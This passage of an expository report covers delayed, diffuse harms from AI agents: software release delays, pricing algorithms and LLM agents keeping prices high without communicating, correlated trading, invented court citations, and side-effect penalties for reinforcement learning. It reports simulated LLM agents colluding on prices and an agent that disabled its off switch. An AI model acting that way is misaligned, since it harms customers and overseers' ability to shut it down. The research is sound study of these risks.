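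Disclosure can also help maintainers trace a fault across projects, which may matter more when the fault is slow to appear. Copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistake, so an agent that mishandles leap days in one library has probably done so in others. If contributors label agent-written changes with the model's name and version, a maintainer who finds the fault in 2028 can tell other projects which changes to check. GitHub projects often combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase the label, so they would need to keep a separate record.

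### Waiting before adopting a new release

A company can also protect itself by refusing any release younger than a set age, such as seven days. Tools such as the package manager pnpm and GitHub's updater Dependabot have a setting for this. If someone discovers within the week that a release is malicious or broken, the company never installs it. This protection takes almost no effort, and it works well against attacks that people detect within hours.

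But somebody has to detect them. Suppose $n$ users install a release at once, each has a chance $q$ per day of noticing a fault, and everyone else waits $w$ days. The chance that someone notices before the others install it is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^{nw}$$

If each early user has a one in 100,000 chance per day of catching the fault, 10,000 early users have about a 50% chance of catching it before a seven-day wait ends. With 1,000 early users, the chance falls to 7%. If everyone waits, it is zero, and they all install the faulty release a week later. Each company is safer if it waits while others go first, but the setting protects less as more people turn it on.

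The xz Utils case shows how much can depend on one early user. Nearly every Linux system includes this file compression tool. On 24 February 2024, a contributor who had begun helping the project in 2021 released a version with a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it on 29 March. He was measuring a database's speed when he noticed that remote logins to his computer took about half a second too long. He was running a development version of the Debian operating system that already included the new release, which had not yet reached the stable versions on most servers.

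The slow schedule of stable versions therefore worked as a waiting period that protected a very large number of computers. But a seven-day wait would have ended almost four weeks before the discovery. If Freund had also been waiting, the backdoor might have reached the stable versions before anyone noticed it.

Security companies can detect some malicious packages without relying on users, by scanning new packages as they appear. Sonatype has logged more than 1.2 million malicious packages since 2019. If everyone waits a week before installing a new release, the scanners have that week to check it. They are much less useful against honest mistakes, such as a wrong date calculation, because these don't resemble attacks.

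Waiting also delays repairs, so a company that waits seven days before installing any update stays exposed for a week after a fix comes out. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* reports that 87% of organisations already run at least one service with a known, exploitable vulnerability, though Datadog sells security products. An exemption for security fixes is sensible, but an attacker could label a malicious release a security fix, so someone other than the publisher should have to confirm the label.

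A better arrangement would stagger the waits. Test machines could install a release on the first day, ordinary office computers after a week and hospital systems after a month. This would work like a canary release without a central operator, provided the early users reported any problems. Large companies are the obvious candidates to go first, since they can run a new version on test systems and they benefit from the free software. However, a fault that takes two years to appear would still reach everyone, because even the longest wait is only a month.

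### Finding faults with AI

An AI system that reads the code could find a fault before it harms anyone. Qu trained a model called VulnBERT to judge whether a kernel change introduces a vulnerability. On changes from 2024, which were not in its training data, the model caught 92.2% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the safe ones.

The model's warnings become less reliable as faulty changes become rarer. Qu reported a precision (the share of flagged changes that were really faulty) of 98.7%, which implies that about half of the test changes were faulty. If the real share were one in 100, then out of 10,000 changes the model would catch 92 of the 100 faulty ones and raise about 119 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Reviewers would still have only about 211 changes to check instead of 10,000. The bigger limitation is that the model learned from bugs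 people had already found, so its score may be a poor guide to how well it would catch kinds of bug that nobody has noticed.

General-purpose models have done much more than sort changes by risk. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 faults that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 faults that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a stronger example, because human experts had studied the field for decades.

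Finding bugs could therefore become much faster, but fixing them may not keep up. AI World reports a rise in invalid bug reports and notes that many important projects have only one or two maintainers. These maintainers have to check each report, write or review a fix, and make sure it breaks nothing else. AI can do part of this work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that when an agent's merged code was fixed, the same agent wrote the fix 69.6% of the time. But if a volunteer must approve every fix, that approval can still be the slowest step.

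The fix then has to reach users. If AI cut discovery from four years to one week, Ubuntu's median of 101 days would become the longer delay. The nearly 40 million Log4j downloads came years after both discovery and repair. Faster discovery provides the first evidence of a fault sooner, but it doesn't help a company that doesn't know it uses the library.

A published fix can make some people less safe, because it shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can use AI to turn it into an attack before slower users update. The owner of a router that no longer gets updates was better off while nobody knew about the flaw. Finding flaws before a change is merged avoids this problem, because no user has the code yet. Projects should therefore run AI checks on new changes first, and search old code only as fast as they can finish and deliver the repairs.

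## Acting on markets and public institutions

A bad price is much easier to withdraw than a flawed software library. A petrol station can restore yesterday's price in seconds, so a gate that checks only reversibility would let an agent set prices freely. But when competing stations all use pricing software, they may gradually stop undercutting one another, and the effect on what drivers pay can take more than a year to become clear.

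### German petrol stations

The best measurement of this effect comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses the prices that German stations have had to report in real time since 2013. The same reports give each station's software live data on its rivals' prices.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. In the 2021 working paper, they looked for the week in which each station's pricing changed most sharply on each of three measures: the number of price changes per day, their average size, and the time taken to respond to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these sharp changes occurred within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017.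 The final version, which two of the researchers summarised in an article of the same name (Clark and Ershov, 2023), used four measures, including responses to oil prices and the weather, and estimated the share of adopters at about 20%.

Stations that buy software may also have better managers or be on busier roads. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of other stations in its brand that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper, but its decision shouldn't depend on any one station's circumstances.

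The table gives the 2021 estimates for postcode areas with exactly two stations. The margin is the pump price minus tax and the wholesale cost, and it averaged about 8.4 cents per litre where neither station had adopted.

| Adoption in the area | Change in margin, cents per litre | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One station only | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both stations, whole period | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
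| Both, first six months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Both, months 7 to 12 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Both, after more than a year | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

Margins rose by 38% where both stations adopted. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40% for the final version, which also covers areas with three stations. Pump prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

Only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station areas had two adopters, so the estimates are imprecise, and some stations may be misclassified. The rise in margins may also have begun before it became statistically clear. Still, two results suggest that the software weakened competition. Stations with no competitor in their postcode area saw no significant change in average margin, although better demand forecasts should have helped them too. Margins in the two-adopter areas also rose over time, whereas they would have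 started high and then fallen if the software had simply been bad at competing.

The researchers could measure the effect only because stations adopted the software at different times. About 780 of the areas had no adopters and served as a control group. If every station in Germany had switched in the same week, the researchers could have made only a before/after comparison. Even with good data and a control group, the final study appeared about seven years after the software spread.

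### How prices rise without an agreement

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time each round. If they all compete, each earns $\pi_N = 0.08$ per round. If they all charge the monopoly price, each earns $\pi_M = 0.20$. A firm that cuts its price while the others keep charging the monopoly price earns $\pi_D = 0.34$ in that round, so it has a strong reason to cut.

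But suppose the other firms respond by competing for $k$ rounds before prices recover. The firm that cut its price gains 0.14 once and then loses 0.12 in each of those rounds. Cutting doesn't pay if

$$k(\pi_M-\pi_N) > \pi_D-\pi_M$$

which is already true for two rounds. A program can discover this by trial and error. It tries a lower price, its rivals match the cut, and its profit falls. It tries a higher price, and the rivals, which have learned the same lesson, don't undercut it. Prices can then stay high even though nobody has proposed it and the programs have never exchanged a message.

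In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found that simple learning programs punished a price cut for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. The programs' profit margins barely changed for the first 500,000 rounds, which would take at least a year if each round lasted a few minutes.

Speed strengthens the effect. A station that undercuts its rival gains a day of extra sales if the rival checks prices every morning, but only five minutes of them if the rival uses software that responds within that time. In the German areas with two adopters, Assad and colleagues found that the chance of a station matching a rival's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no comparable change for price increases. The faster matching was detectable in the first six months, when the change in margins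 was not yet detectable, so it might have worked as a surrogate measure if someone had been monitoring it.

Clark and Ershov describe another route, in which competitors buy software from the same supplier, whose program uses data from all of them to coordinate them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the German stations shared a supplier. In most countries, buying pricing software independently doesn't break competition law, because a breach requires communication between competitors.

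### Experiments with language models

Agents built on language models may learn to keep prices high in less than a year. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two such agents in a simulated market for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning avoiding price wars or punishing rivals. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the focus on long-term profit, the agents' earnings came close to a monopolist's. Prices rose less when the instructions mentioned selling more at a lower price.

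The agents often mentioned price wars in their written reasoning. To test whether this reasoning affected their prices, the researchers reset a run to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main result also held in a later test with GPT-5.2.

The main objection to such experiments is that real competitors rarely use identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the agents one feature at a time.

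| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents that value long-term profit | 22% |
| One of these and one that considers only short-term profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One agent and one older learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three long-term agents | 36% |
| Four long-term agents | 11% |
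| Five long-term agents | 3% |

These figures suggest that high prices depend on having few sellers with similar aims and equal information. But Lee found that four sellers can also keep prices high with some models. He tested the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning set to a minimum. Markets of four Claude agents captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT agents captured none of it because their prices drifted so high that customers left.

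Mixing the models didn't reliably lower prices either. Across all combinations, mixed markets did not differ significantly from single-model markets. Only the market with one agent from each model was significantly more competitive than the single-model average. In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, while DeepSeek earned the most. A regulator that fined whichever seller raised prices first could therefore miss the one that profited most.

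How a seller connects the model to its market also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set one price each round kept prices high. When agents instead saw a summary of their own profits and updated a range of possible prices every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

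Most of the ordinary learning programs in the same study ended up competing, though some needed millions of rounds. Lee reviews other work in which researchers argue that some apparent collusion arises because a program stops experimenting too early. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. The label makes little difference to customers, but it matters for the remedy, since more experimentation might fix a program that has merely stopped too soon.

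All these markets are artificial, and Keppo and colleagues note that real deployments are too recent to have produced public data on a useful scale. If the results carry over to real markets, the delay could be much shorter than in Germany, because language models reach high prices within a few dozen rounds, which is a month or two if prices change daily. This would leave less time to step in, but it would make a trial in a few towns far more practical.

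### Trading agents that react alike

Pricing agents have to learn how their rivals respond, but trading agents can move a market together just by reading the same news in the same way. Imagine 100 funds, each with a 10% chance of selling when a certain kind of news arrives. On average, 10 of them sell. The standard deviation of the number of sellers is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

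where $N$ is the number of funds, $p$ is each fund's chance of selling, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two funds' decisions. If they decide independently, $\sigma$ is 3 and there will hardly ever be more than 20 sellers. If $\rho$ is 0.5, $\sigma$ is about 21, and half the funds might well sell at once. Each sale could be prudent and pass its own fund's gate. But heavy selling lowers the price, which can lead other agents to sell and buyers to withdraw.

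Similar training makes correlated decisions more likely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that even models from different companies make strongly correlated forecasting errors. But trades also depend on the investor's holdings and goals, so a pension fund and a short-term trader can respond to the same news in opposite ways. Human investors also followed one another into bubbles and panics long before AI, so the question is how much AI adds to this herding.

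In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee's assessment that month considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information.

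The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created to monitor financial risks across borders, warned in a consultation about reliance on a few suppliers of models, data and computing (The Asian Banker, *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*). This reliance could lead banks to act alike and deepen a downturn. In October, Lai (2026) reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the board had issued 12 practices for financial institutions, which the FSB now lists as final. A bank that follows these practices may still not know how many other banks would sell on the same signal.

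The FSB considers cyber risk from AI more urgent than herding. In August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned of a possible disorderly fall in markets and of risks from frontier AI in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). The letter's "most immediate concern" was cyber risk, as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. These warnings are about what could happen and don't measure what trading agents have done.

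### Fast crashes and slow changes

Markets already defend against sudden falls by pausing trading. On 6 May 2010, US share prices dropped by several percent within minutes as automated traders sold to one another. An automatic safeguard paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, a partial rollback. US exchanges now halt all share trading if the main index falls by 7% in a day, with further limits at 13% and 20%.

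These circuit breakers work because a crash is obvious and a pause gives people time to think. A slow change never triggers them. A market that loses 0.1% every trading day falls by 22% in 250 days without coming near the 7% limit on any day. A circuit breaker shouldn't automatically stop such a decline either, because the decline may reflect real bad news.

No daily limit could have caught the German margin increase either. The total increase was 3.2 cents over more than a year, while a typical single price change at the adopting stations was almost 3 cents. Only a comparison with similar areas could separate the trend from daily price changes.

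### False comments and invented court decisions

Public institutions don't have a price that anyone can track, so their evidence comes from individual cases.

| Case | False material | Time until someone found it | What happened to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consultation on net neutrality, 2017 | Nearly 18 million of more than 22 million comments | Weeks for the first signs, four years for the count | The regulator decided with the comments still on file |
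| US consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, 2019 | 1,001 of 1,810 comments | Never, until their author revealed it | He withdrew them |
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | Six invented decisions | About two weeks | The judge fined the lawyers and made them notify the judges named in the fakes |
| *Shahid v. Esaam*, Georgia, 2025 | Two invented decisions in a signed court order | Until the appeal | The appeals court cancelled the order |
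| Federal securities case, New Jersey, 2025 | Invented quotations in a judge's opinion | About three weeks | The judge withdrew the opinion |

New York's attorney general found that a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of the 2017 comments, and that a 19-year-old student on the other side had submitted 7.7 million with simple software. Language models did not write the 2017 comments. The Idaho comments are closer to what an agent could do today. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, generated them with GPT-2, an early language model, to test the public comment system. People he asked to tell his comments from human ones did no better than chance.

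Courts found the false material sooner because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation, while nobody has the same reason to check who wrote a public comment. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of cases involving AI-invented material. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025, but it can include only cases where a court noticed the problem. The risk of a court missing invented material is probably greatest where one side has no lawyer, or where a judge signs an order that one side drafted, as happened in Georgia. Once a real ruling cites an invented decision, later lawyers can cite that ruling in good faith.

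It is harder to show that false comments change decisions. US agencies have to consider arguments, not votes, so a million copies of one comment carry no more weight than one. A thousand different and plausible AI-written comments would take much more work to answer. But some of them would come from people with a real interest in the rule who needed help writing, and an agency that discarded everything AI-written would ignore those people too.

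### Lock-in

A court can cancel an order fairly easily if only the two parties have acted on it. A rule or technical standard is subject to lock-in, which means that reversing it gets harder every month as other people rebuild their own systems around it, even though its text stays as easy to change as ever.

For example, a tax authority might adopt an electronic invoice format that an agent drafted and that contains a costly flaw. Let $n$ businesses adapt their systems each month, and let each need to spend $s$ to change them again. After $t$ months, reversing the format costs $nst$. If the benefit of removing the flaw is $B$, reversal is worthwhile only until

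$$t^* = \frac{B}{ns}$$

If 2,000 businesses adapt each month, reversal costs £500 for each of them, and the benefit of reversing is £6 million, the limit is six months. If the first evidence of the flaw arrives in month nine, reversal costs £9 million, and the authority would do better to live with the flaw even though rollback is still possible. The limit may come sooner, because large businesses, which cost more to switch back, often adapt first.

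People can also come to depend on behavior that no rule requires. Cloudflare had to restore the old order of its DNS records because other companies' software relied on it, although the 1987 standard had never clearly required that order.

Lock-in can be useful. Businesses invest in a common format because they expect it to last, and they would lose that confidence if an authority reversed every imperfect rule. The danger is that a mistake will become permanent before anyone can discover it.

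### Whether acceptable actions can erode institutions

Some researchers think that AI could damage institutions through a long series of reasonable steps. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that safety tests concentrate on dramatic disasters and single bad outputs, and so miss harm that depends on repetition. An office that relies on similar AI recommendations in thousands of cases might reinforce the same bias each time, even though no single decision looks wrong.

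Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe how bias in an AI model can spread. One widely used model can carry the same error into hiring, lending and content moderation. Police forces that use predictions based on past records may send more officers to the same districts, and the extra policing then produces more records there. Hacker and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, since a smaller model inside critical infrastructure could do more damage.

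*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence without any AI system disobeying its operator. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Institutions that keep slower human staff are outcompeted, and the winners can use their wealth to change laws and culture in their favour.

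The overloaded public office from the earlier example could take a small step in this direction by buying an agent to read and answer its letters, a sensible purchase with 135,000 of them waiting. Residents' agents would then be writing to the office's agent, and officials might no longer hear what residents complain about. Every purchase and every letter would be acceptable, and residents might even be happier with the quick replies.

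The most obvious objection is that hardly anyone has observed this happening. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) covers herding, silent price coordination and unofficial social scoring by agents, but it uses invented scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system. Li and colleagues present their comparison with social media as a guide to what researchers should investigate, not as proof that repeated AI use is harmful.

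Attribution is a deeper problem. Suppose that trust in the courts, on a 100-point scale, falls by $b$ points a year and also varies randomly with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. By the same standards as in the persuasion calculations, detecting the decline takes $n$ annual surveys, where

$$b\sqrt{\frac{n(n^2-1)}{12}} \geq 2.8\,\sigma$$

If trust fell by one point a year, with random variation of five points, researchers would need 14 years to know that it had fallen. They still wouldn't know whether AI was the cause, because there would be no country without AI to compare with.

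Li and colleagues reply that difficulty in measuring a harm isn't evidence that it is absent. That is true, but the difficulty isn't evidence of harm either, and a theory can't be tested if it treats every year without visible harm as consistent with slow decline. Its supporters would do better to name specific signs of decline in advance, such as the share of appeals that no official reads or the time it takes to overturn a wrong decision.

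Institutions also respond to pressure. Judges began fining lawyers for invented citations within months of the first cases, and legislatures can require a human decision where they think it matters. AI could help by checking every citation in a filing or helping a tenant understand an eviction notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* partly anticipates these points, arguing that people can defend their institutions only while those institutions still depend on them, and that each person gains from delegating to AI today, regardless of how that affects everyone's influence later.

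The German fuel prices show that automated decisions that look harmless individually can slowly add up to a measurable cost. But that was a narrow market with complete price records and hundreds of unaffected areas, and the cost was a few cents a litre. A permanent loss of human influence is several steps further, and most of those steps are supported by arguments but not yet by measurements.

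## Deciding whether to act before the effects can be seen

An operator deciding whether an agent should take an action with slow, worldwide effects can't see those effects first, but can often wait for other evidence, such as a test, an expert's opinion or news from another country. In the 1970s, economists studying forests and roads worked out when such evidence is worth the delay.

### The value of waiting

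Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land now or later. Development is permanent, while leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average will make too many irreversible decisions, even if they don't mind risk. The average leaves out option value, the benefit of keeping the choice open until they know more.

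Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument for two periods. Let $X$ be the unknown net benefit of an action, and let $E$ stand for the average over everything that might happen. Doing nothing is worth zero. If waiting is free, the option value is

$$E[\max(X,0)] - \max(E[X],0)$$

The first term is the value of learning $X$ and then choosing, and the second is the value of choosing today. The difference can't be negative, because someone who learns $X$ is free to ignore it.

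However, waiting usually has a downside. Suppose an action has an 8% chance of being harmful, and that it gains 10 if harmless and loses 100 if harmful. Waiting one period shrinks both amounts by a tenth.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 | 1.2 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.9 × (0.92 × 10) | 8.28 |
| Wait for a forecast that catches half the harmful cases, with no false alarms | 0.9 × (0.92 × 10 − 0.04 × 100) | 4.68 |
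| Wait and learn nothing | 0.9 × 1.2 | 1.08 |

Waiting for the truth is worth 7.08 more than acting now, because learning adds 7.2 and the delay subtracts 0.12. Fisher treated the value of information and the value of being able to wait as the same thing. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* found flaws in the published version of his proof and separated the two, and Traeger (2014) later gave their exact relation in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The distinction matters for gates because an approval queue that only holds an action for a week incurs the loss from delay and provides no information.

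Even a weak forecast can justify a short wait. In this example, a forecast that flagged only 2% of the harmful cases would be worth waiting for if it flagged none of the harmless ones. One that flagged half the harmful cases would be worth waiting for even if it also flagged up to 42% of the harmless ones. A forecast that flagged half of both kinds would be useless, and an operator who followed it would end up with 0.54, less than half the value of acting now.

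The decision in this example depends heavily on the chance of harm, which hardly anyone could estimate well. Acting now is worthwhile only if that chance is below one in 11, or 9.1%. At 10%, acting now loses 1 on average.

An operator who ignores harm to strangers is probably making a bigger mistake than one who ignores option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Option value justified more conservation there, but it mattered much less than putting a proper value on the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

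### Evidence that doesn't depend on acting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. Actions with global, slow effects often violate this assumption. Waiting is worthwhile only when something other than the action itself supplies the evidence. If publishing a post is the only way to learn what it does, an operator who waits nine months will know no more than on the first day.

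The four kinds of action differ in how much evidence can arrive this way.

| Kind of action | What an operator can learn without taking it | What only the action shows |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing information | Whether the facts are right, and whether defenders have repaired a flaw that the post would reveal | How far the post spreads and what readers do with it |
| Persuading very large numbers of people | How much a few thousand volunteers have changed their minds months after a conversation | How opinion moves when everyone hears the same arguments |
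| Changing open-source software | Whether the code passes tests, including tests with the clock set to 29 February | Which unknown programs rely on the old behaviour |
| Acting on markets or institutions | What happened when another country tried something similar | How local competitors, officials and courts respond |

Software allows the most independent learning, because a computer can run the code thousands of times before any user has it. Publishing comes next, at least for errors of fact and technical secrets. A persuasion study with volunteers can measure lasting effects on individuals, though it has to run as long as the effects it measures. Markets and institutions allow the least. For example, the German petrol study is useful evidence for a regulator in another country, but it can't show how that country's stations would behave.

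The 1974 results also concern all-or-nothing choices. When people can choose how much to do, uncertainty doesn't always favour delay, and a small version of the action may be better than either waiting or going ahead in full.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described a similar problem for whole technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which thought the worst problem cars would cause was dust from untarred roads.

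Collingridge advised people to assume that they will be wrong, even with better forecasting, and to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up early and are easy to fix. An agent's operator can apply this by looking for the version of an action that is easiest to correct. The maintainer of a software library can ship a new function switched off by default, and a public authority can adopt a rule that lapses after a year unless someone renews it.

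The tax authority with the flawed invoice format had only six months to reverse it. If the authority had required software that could read both formats, and this had halved the cost of switching back, it would have had 12 months. Evidence arriving in month nine would then have come in time.

Collingridge's advice works less well when the evidence takes years to appear, because people keep building on a mistake until somebody notices it. It also offers little help with actions that have no correctable version, such as publishing a working attack on an encryption method, since readers can't be made to forget it.

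### Precaution and its costs

Many people apply the precautionary principle to actions with worldwide reach and delayed consequences. Under this principle, people should guard against serious harm even without proof that it will happen. Under strict versions, whoever wants to act must show that the action is safe.

The precautionary principle is most convincing when limited to harm that would be both worldwide and permanent. Averages are a good guide to ordinary risks because the gains from many decisions offset the occasional loss, but they are a poor guide when a single loss would leave nobody able to make up for it. If each of 100 independent actions has a 1% chance of causing such a loss, the chance that at least one does is 63%, however beneficial the others are. The people who want to act also usually know most about the action and gain most from it, so it is reasonable to ask them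 for evidence that it is safe.

One difficulty is deciding which harms count as irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. That includes losses caused by waiting. In the OECD's example of climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, but neither can the climate that people lose by postponing the cuts until the science improves.

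The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an agent must decide how long to test a security fix. Suppose a flawed library runs on a million servers, and attackers break into 500 of them a day. The agent has written a fix, but it has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would harm every server as much as a break-in. Releasing it untested would damage 10,000 servers on average. If one day of testing catches half of such faults, it prevents damage to 5,000 servers on average, while attackers break into 500. If another 29 days would catch the rest, they would protect another 5,000 servers, but attackers would break into 14,500 more. The best choice is to test for a day and then release the fix.

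A gate that always treats refusal as safe would get this wrong, and it wouldn't record the break-ins as the result of a decision. The precautionary principle gives a clear answer only if just one of the options, acting or refusing, could cause permanent, worldwide harm. If both could, the operator still has to compare uncertain estimates.

### Penalising side effects

In the late 2010s, AI safety researchers tried to build caution into the agent itself. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and subtracted a penalty when the agent disturbed its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent a total reward of

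$$r - \beta\, d(s; s')$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the state of the world after the action, and $s'$ is a baseline state. The function $d$ measures how far $s$ departs from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that counts.

The choice of baseline can create strange behaviour. With the starting state as the baseline, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt, preventing a customer from eating it. With a baseline in which the agent had never acted, another agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, and put it back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step avoided both problems.

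To measure $d$, Krakovna and colleagues used relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can get to each possible state $x$ of the world:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of all states, and $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent is already in state $x$, lower if getting there takes many steps, and 0 if the agent cannot get there. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty.

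Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea as attainable utility preservation. Their penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The goals can be random, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise the agent could disable its off switch without penalty.

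Comparing the state after an action with the state after doing nothing can miss delayed effects if the comparison is made immediately. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact right afterwards, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline for the next action. Both teams therefore simulated the future from each state, with the agent idle in both simulations. The vase breaks only in the simulation that starts after the action, and the penalty covers the difference.

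Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at the ninth step. Their version without a simulation disabled its off switch, because shutdown came one step too late for the penalty to include it. Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones. If each step were a day and the weight fell by 1% a day, all the days after day 270 would together get about 7% of the total weight.

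The simulations in both sets of experiments used a perfect model of a tiny grid world. Nobody has such a model of readers, voters or markets, and a penalty can't include harm that the model fails to predict. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. An agent holding back an urgent security fix is in a similar position.

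### Later versions for language models

These penalties are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers have adapted them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extended attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe everything and must rely on their beliefs. It gives the agent five aims, in order of priority: deferring to humans, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. Nayebi proved an upper limit on how often such an agent breaks its safety rules, but the limit rises as the agent's learned version of each aim gets less accurate.

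*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the simulated goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty grows with the difference between their scores for an action and for a safe default. Its weight rises after each harmful action and falls after harmless ones, which brings the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. In a text-based game with a 10% target, the penalty reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and its average game reward from 54 to 49.

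The method needs someone to report whether each action did harm. Overman and Bayati proved that if reports arrive up to $D$ actions late, the average harm over the first $n$ actions is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{K + D}{n}$$

where $K$ depends on the settings. They describe the effect of delay as temporary, which is true but can mean a very long time. For an agent that takes 100 actions a day with effects that appear after nine months, $D$ is 27,000. The delay adds less than one percentage point to the limit only after 2.7 million actions, or about 74 years. This is a worst case, and a cautious starting weight would help. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, since it controls how often harm happens over the long run.

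*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes ToolEmu, which testers can use to look for dangerous actions before deployment. A language model imitates the results of tool calls, so the actions have no real consequences. This is useful for catching an action that would delete a file, but the imitation of a slow social effect is only as good as the model's predictions.

### How well AI predicts consequences

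Recent tests suggest that these predictions are still weak. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) built a planner that simulates each possible action three steps ahead, rejects the unsafe ones, and defers if no safe action remains. The tests used artificial systems whose true behaviour was known. The rate of unsafe choices was scaled so that 0 is the rate for a planner that knows the system's rules and 1 is the rate for a planner that predicts no change. With the best learned model, the scaled rate was 0.25 in systems with 10 variables and 0.41 in systems with 20. The simulation prevented many unsafe choices, but it worked less well in the larger systems, and an economy has far more than 20 variables.

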